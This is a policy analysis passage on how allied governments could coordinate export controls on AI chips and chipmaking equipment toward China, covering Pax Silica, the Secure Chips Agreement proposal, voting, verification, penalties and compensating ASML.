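An allied control regime is an agreement among supplier governments about what to withhold, from whom, and what happens if one of them sells anyway. CoCom was one during the Cold War, and Wassenaar is a looser one in which Russia can veto new controls. CSIS argued in 2025 that the existing regimes are too slow and inflexible for the targeted controls Washington has placed on China, so American strategy depends on what allies can do outside them. So far allies have used parallel control lists, unpublished understandings and American-led partnerships, while researchers have proposed firmer arrangements.

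### What exists and what is only proposed

Pax Silica is the broadest of the American-led partnerships. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

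The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships in minerals, chips, data centers, AI models and energy. The closest it comes to export controls is a line saying that signatories should help one another enforce their existing rules for protecting sensitive technologies. It has no control list, voting rule, rule on undercutting, penalty or compensation, so a signatory can sell anything to China without violating it. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, calls the commitments vague and the membership criteria unclear. The vagueness probably helped persuade 25 governments to sign. Members get some benefits, including a State Department program to speed up trade in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

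The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department has renamed the American SI Exports Program, promotes sales by groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a full package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). It drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November Commerce named the first 33 groups, whose packages get faster export license reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

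Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. For export controls, that could mean reserving the faster reviews for buyers that check their customers.

Washington also negotiates directly with countries that want chips. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate there. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. If all the chips were Nvidia B300s, they would equal 750,000 H100s, 15 times the basic country cap in the repealed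 Diffusion Rule.

One proposal for a formal regime is "Wassenaar minus one," the current arrangement without Russia, which American and EU officials discussed in January 2024. Expelling Russia would require its consent, but the other members can act without Russia, and already do much of this through parallel national lists and the EU's 2025 update. CSIS reports that experts favor "mini-regimes" of important technology suppliers, such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, modeled on the G7. Small groups share information and decide faster.

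Other researchers want a global agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN that would set technical thresholds for chips, sort buyers into classes and limit how many chips each class could buy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a treaty whose members would share a list of restricted countries and, in effect, require a license from an international authority.

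The proposal with the most detailed terms is the Secure Chips Agreement, from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would develop similar safeguards for advanced AI. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to countries that did not comply, and could resume sales if those countries later did. Belfield sets out four phases:

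1. Chip companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry. Six companies could provide the first reports: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Members require security features in the chips, possibly including location checks, limits on networking and a remote switch-off.
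4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency's safeguards.

The first three phases would strengthen existing controls even if governments never agreed to the fourth.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Participants | Duty to restrict sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment understanding of 2023 | Exists, text unpublished | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Set by each country's own rules |
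| US license exception of 2024 | Exists | Countries with matching controls | Requires licensing, not refusal |
| Pax Silica | Exists | 25 signatories by August 2026 | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Exists | US government and company groups | None on foreign governments |
| Gulf chip deals | Exist | United States and each buyer country | Buyers accept security conditions |
| Wassenaar without Russia | Proposed, partly in effect through parallel lists | Up to 41 members | Common control list |
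| Small supplier regime | Proposed | Main chip and equipment suppliers | Terms still open |
| Global chip treaty | Proposed | Any country that joins | Shared restrictions under an international body |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Proposed | Five supplier countries, then importers | No large sales to countries outside the safeguards |

### Who belongs and who decides

A regime can admit every supplier or only the countries whose sales would defeat a particular control. Belfield counts five countries that matter for advanced AI chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

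A small membership also makes consensus easier. If each member independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 42 Wassenaar members would agree 12 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for CoCom's 17 members and 77 percent for a group of five suppliers. In practice objections are not independent, and much of Wassenaar's recent trouble comes from Russia alone, so keeping out a hostile member matters more than keeping the group small.

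Majority voting would prevent one member from blocking everyone else, but a member that lost a vote would still issue its own export licenses. Weighting votes by market share would have the same problem. Suppose the United States had 45 percent of the votes on chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands and Japan 25 percent each and South Korea 5 percent. The United States and Japan could then vote to control ASML's machines over Dutch objections, much as Washington tried to impose its pipeline ban on European companies in 1982. If votes were weighted by each item's market, the Netherlands would have all the votes on EUV machines and would just be setting its own policy.

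Majority voting makes more sense for removing items from the control list than for adding them. The 1987 National Academies panel thought a single veto did the most harm in removals. Members might also be more willing to accept new controls if a majority could end them. But a majority could lift controls on an item that only one member makes and wants to keep controlling, so that member should keep the right to refuse its own exports.

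Small groups face the objection that a few rich countries have no right to decide who may have advanced AI. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, for allowing some countries a dangerous capability and denying it to others. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield replies that the agreement would treat countries according to their conduct and, unlike the current controls, would give China a way to regain access.

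That reply depends on who judges. Belfield expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, and Beijing would have little reason to trust its verdicts. A narrower regime is easier to defend, because a government needs no international mandate to refuse an export from its own territory. Legitimacy matters more when suppliers need help from countries that did not help write the rules, as they do with data centers.

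### Keeping the list current

Wassenaar's annual meeting is too slow to keep up with chips, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a regime whose council would update the control list regularly. The regime would set thresholds for memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, as well as processing speed. A threshold on processing speed alone could miss chips like the H20, which combined low processing speed with high memory bandwidth.

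Buyers can stockpile before a control takes effect, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024, and more frequent meetings would not prevent this. A standstill rule could help by requiring members to pause new sales as soon as one of them formally proposes a control. A government might abuse the rule to freeze a competitor's sales, so the pause would need a short limit, perhaps 60 days.

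The regime also needs a way to drop a control once the target can get a substitute. Washington considered substitutes when it wrote its October 2022 equipment controls, which covered 11 types of tool with no foreign equivalent, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. If a substitute appears later and another member makes it, the allies would have reason to ask that member to restrict it too. They would have reason to lift the control only if the substitute came from outside the group.

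A regime could raise its performance threshold whenever an outside supplier catches up. Under that rule, Huawei's Ascend 950DT would justify lifting controls on the slower H20 but not on the H200. However, Huawei will make relatively few 950DTs in 2026, so a test based on quality alone would lift the H20 controls while China was still short of chips. Members would also have to agree on how much supply was enough and for whom.

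Reviews would also need a deadline, since delay helped the Defense Department keep controls in place under the American foreign availability program. If controls ended automatically when a review missed its deadline, members that wanted to sell would have a reason to stall. Letting a majority decide after the deadline would avoid rewarding either side for delay. Experts from members with no company in the market could prepare the evidence.

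### Undercutting, verification and penalties

A supplier regime could adopt the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, which is stronger than Wassenaar's practice of notifying other members after the fact. The rule would work only if members quickly told each other which buyers they had refused and why.

A no-undercut rule would not cover everything Washington objects to. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, complained to Congress in June 2025 that other countries were undermining American controls "by backfilling" and threatened to act alone. But the Netherlands and Japan have published no promise to match every American restriction, and they still allow servicing. Members would have to agree to require licenses for the same activities before they could consult each other about refusals.

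Verification is harder after the goods leave the country. Ansari notes that export controls assume governments can check how buyers use chips, detect diversion and prevent buyers from getting equivalent computing power elsewhere, but the controls provide none of these abilities. Belfield's registry and audits would provide some of them. If an operator had diverted 5 percent of a large stock of chips, a random check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had diverted 1 percent, auditors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Both figures assume that auditors choose the chips themselves and can recognize a fake.

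The six companies Belfield suggests handle much of the chip supply, but the registry would also have to cover the smaller operators in Southeast Asia that worry BIS. Chipmaking equipment is easier to track than chips because there are far fewer machines and the manufacturers' engineers visit them often. A complete ban on servicing would end those visits and make it harder for allies to know where the machines are.

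Penalties need to suit the member. Belfield's main sanction, loss of access to new chips, could be powerful against a country that imports them, though it would take time because the country could keep using the chips it already has. It would be a poor way to punish the Netherlands, since chipmakers need Dutch machines to produce the chips. A better penalty for a supplier would be to release the other members from their promises to it and suspend benefits such as license exceptions.

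Threats can also hurt companies in the country making them. When the Biden administration suggested using the foreign direct product rule against allied toolmakers, shares in AMD fell by more than 10 percent, Applied Materials by 7.8 percent and Nvidia by 6.6 percent, according to CEPA. Investors may have expected tighter limits on all sales to China. The administration then suggested it would exempt the main allied suppliers.

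### Paying allies to withhold

CEPA's main criticism was that American policy offered allies threats and few benefits. The existing benefits do little for companies that lose Chinese customers. License exceptions make it easier to buy American goods, and the AI Exports Program helps American companies sell them, but neither replaces ASML's lost income. None of the proposals described above specifies a payment for lost sales. The MATCH Act requires only that officials brief Congress on possible incentives.

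A published estimate gives a rough idea of what a payment might cost. CEPA reported that new restrictions could cost ASML up to $1.9 billion in sales of older equipment. ASML would lose only the profit on those sales, because it would avoid the cost of building the machines. The table assumes that half the price is profit and treats the loss as one year's. It also uses IO+'s highest figure, $9 billion, which covers all the Chinese sales at risk.

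| Estimate | Lost sales | Lost profit | Lost profit if half the sales go to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPA, older equipment | $1.9 billion | $950 million | $475 million |
| IO+, all Chinese sales at risk | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |

Washington would be the obvious payer because it wants the control most. Under Olson and Zeckhauser's rule, members would share the cost in proportion to their benefits. The three-supplier model uses invented benefits of 10 for the United States, 4 for the Netherlands and 2 for Japan, so they would bear about $594 million, $238 million and $119 million of a $950 million cost. The Netherlands would bear its own share, so ASML would receive about $713 million from the other two governments.

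A full accounting would also include what American toolmakers have lost since 2022. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could reasonably ask why Congress should compensate a Dutch company for giving up sales that they have already given up themselves. If the American losses are large enough, the Netherlands and Japan might owe the United States money.

The governments would also have to agree on what ASML would have sold without the control. ASML already expects China's share of its revenue to fall in 2026. At 2025 revenue, that drop would be about €4.3 billion, far more than the payment in the first row of the table. ASML has the best information but also an incentive to overstate its losses, as exporters did when they claimed foreign availability.

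A guarantee might be easier to agree on than an annual payment. Allied governments could promise to buy machines, or help their own chipmakers buy them, if ASML's sales outside China fell below an agreed level. This would cost little in 2026, while memory makers want more equipment, but much more in a slump, when the temptation to sell to China would be strongest. It would not cover losses from Chinese retaliation, which could hit Dutch companies outside the chip industry.

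The 25 percent tariff on H200s would be an awkward way to pay an ally for withholding machines from China. Raising $950 million would take $3.8 billion in H200 sales to China, which would give China more computing power. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped those sales.

### Whether allies can rely on Washington

CSIS writes that the United States moved first in 2022 partly to prove it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Later US decisions to license the H20 and H200 weakened that message. In December 2025, senior State Department official Jacob Helberg introduced Pax Silica at the same briefing where he defended chip sales to China, saying the administration had "struck the right balance," according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

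Allies also have reason to fear that Washington will trade shared controls for something it wants from Beijing. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Washington was free to suspend its own rule, but an ally that had angered China by passing a matching law would have been left exposed.

The MATCH Act would be a partial solution because it would bind future presidents on chipmaking equipment. But it would not cover chips, and Congress could change it without consulting the Dutch or Japanese governments.

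A reciprocal release clause would let members approve comparable sales to China if one of them approved a listed sale. An American concession on chips could then free ASML to sell more machines, so Washington would have to weigh the loss of allied cooperation when making a deal with Beijing. Because one bad decision could cause the whole regime to collapse, members might require consultation and allow a few weeks to reverse the sale before others could approve their own.

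Members could also require unanimous consent before relaxing a shared control. As CoCom's exceptions in the 1970s showed, the rule restrains Washington only if allies are willing to object. American officials may refuse any rule that limits their freedom to bargain with China, and their reluctance could be a bigger obstacle to a formal regime than allied reluctance to join.

### Which design suits which technology

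Chipmaking equipment is the best candidate for a small regime that decides by consensus. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree on a common list, including parts and servicing, and invite Germany and South Korea to join as suppliers of components and less advanced tools. They could keep a register of machines by serial number and consult before approving a sale that another member had refused. These governments already restrict much of the same equipment, so the most valuable additions would be written terms and some compensation. The hardest disagreement, over older immersion machines, would remain.

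Controls on AI chips need a different group of countries. Sojun Park's article for the MIT Center for International Studies argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and equipment. For high-bandwidth memory, an agreement between the United States and South Korea would cover the three main manufacturers. American law already applies to the Korean companies' products, so Washington may see little need for an agreement while the memory shortage lasts. But Seoul would be easier to persuade during the shortage, when its companies would lose few sales, than afterward.

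Cloud access involves too many countries for a supplier group to manage alone. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight. Host countries could share a standard for checking customers, including who ultimately owns them. They could also pool reports of large rentals, since a customer that rented 700 H200s from each of ten companies would stay below the November threshold at every company but have 7,000 chips in total, nine times the threshold.

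The security terms in the Qatar deal could be a starting point for a common standard, and Singapore's membership in Pax Silica gives Washington at least one important host to approach. In return for checks, BIS could offer hosts lighter licensing, which its November rule does not. Hosts should also help write the standard, which would weaken the objection that suppliers were dictating to them. Companies would still worry about revealing their customers and business secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for a similar reason. He suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centers.

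Open-weight models may defeat any agreement among allied suppliers, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones and can keep doing so. Allies could agree to withhold their strongest closed models from hostile users while giving security teams early access, but this would protect a lead of months at most. Stopping most of the strongest open-weight releases would require China to join the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement. The problem is worse for model weights, because a single release would give everyone the model.
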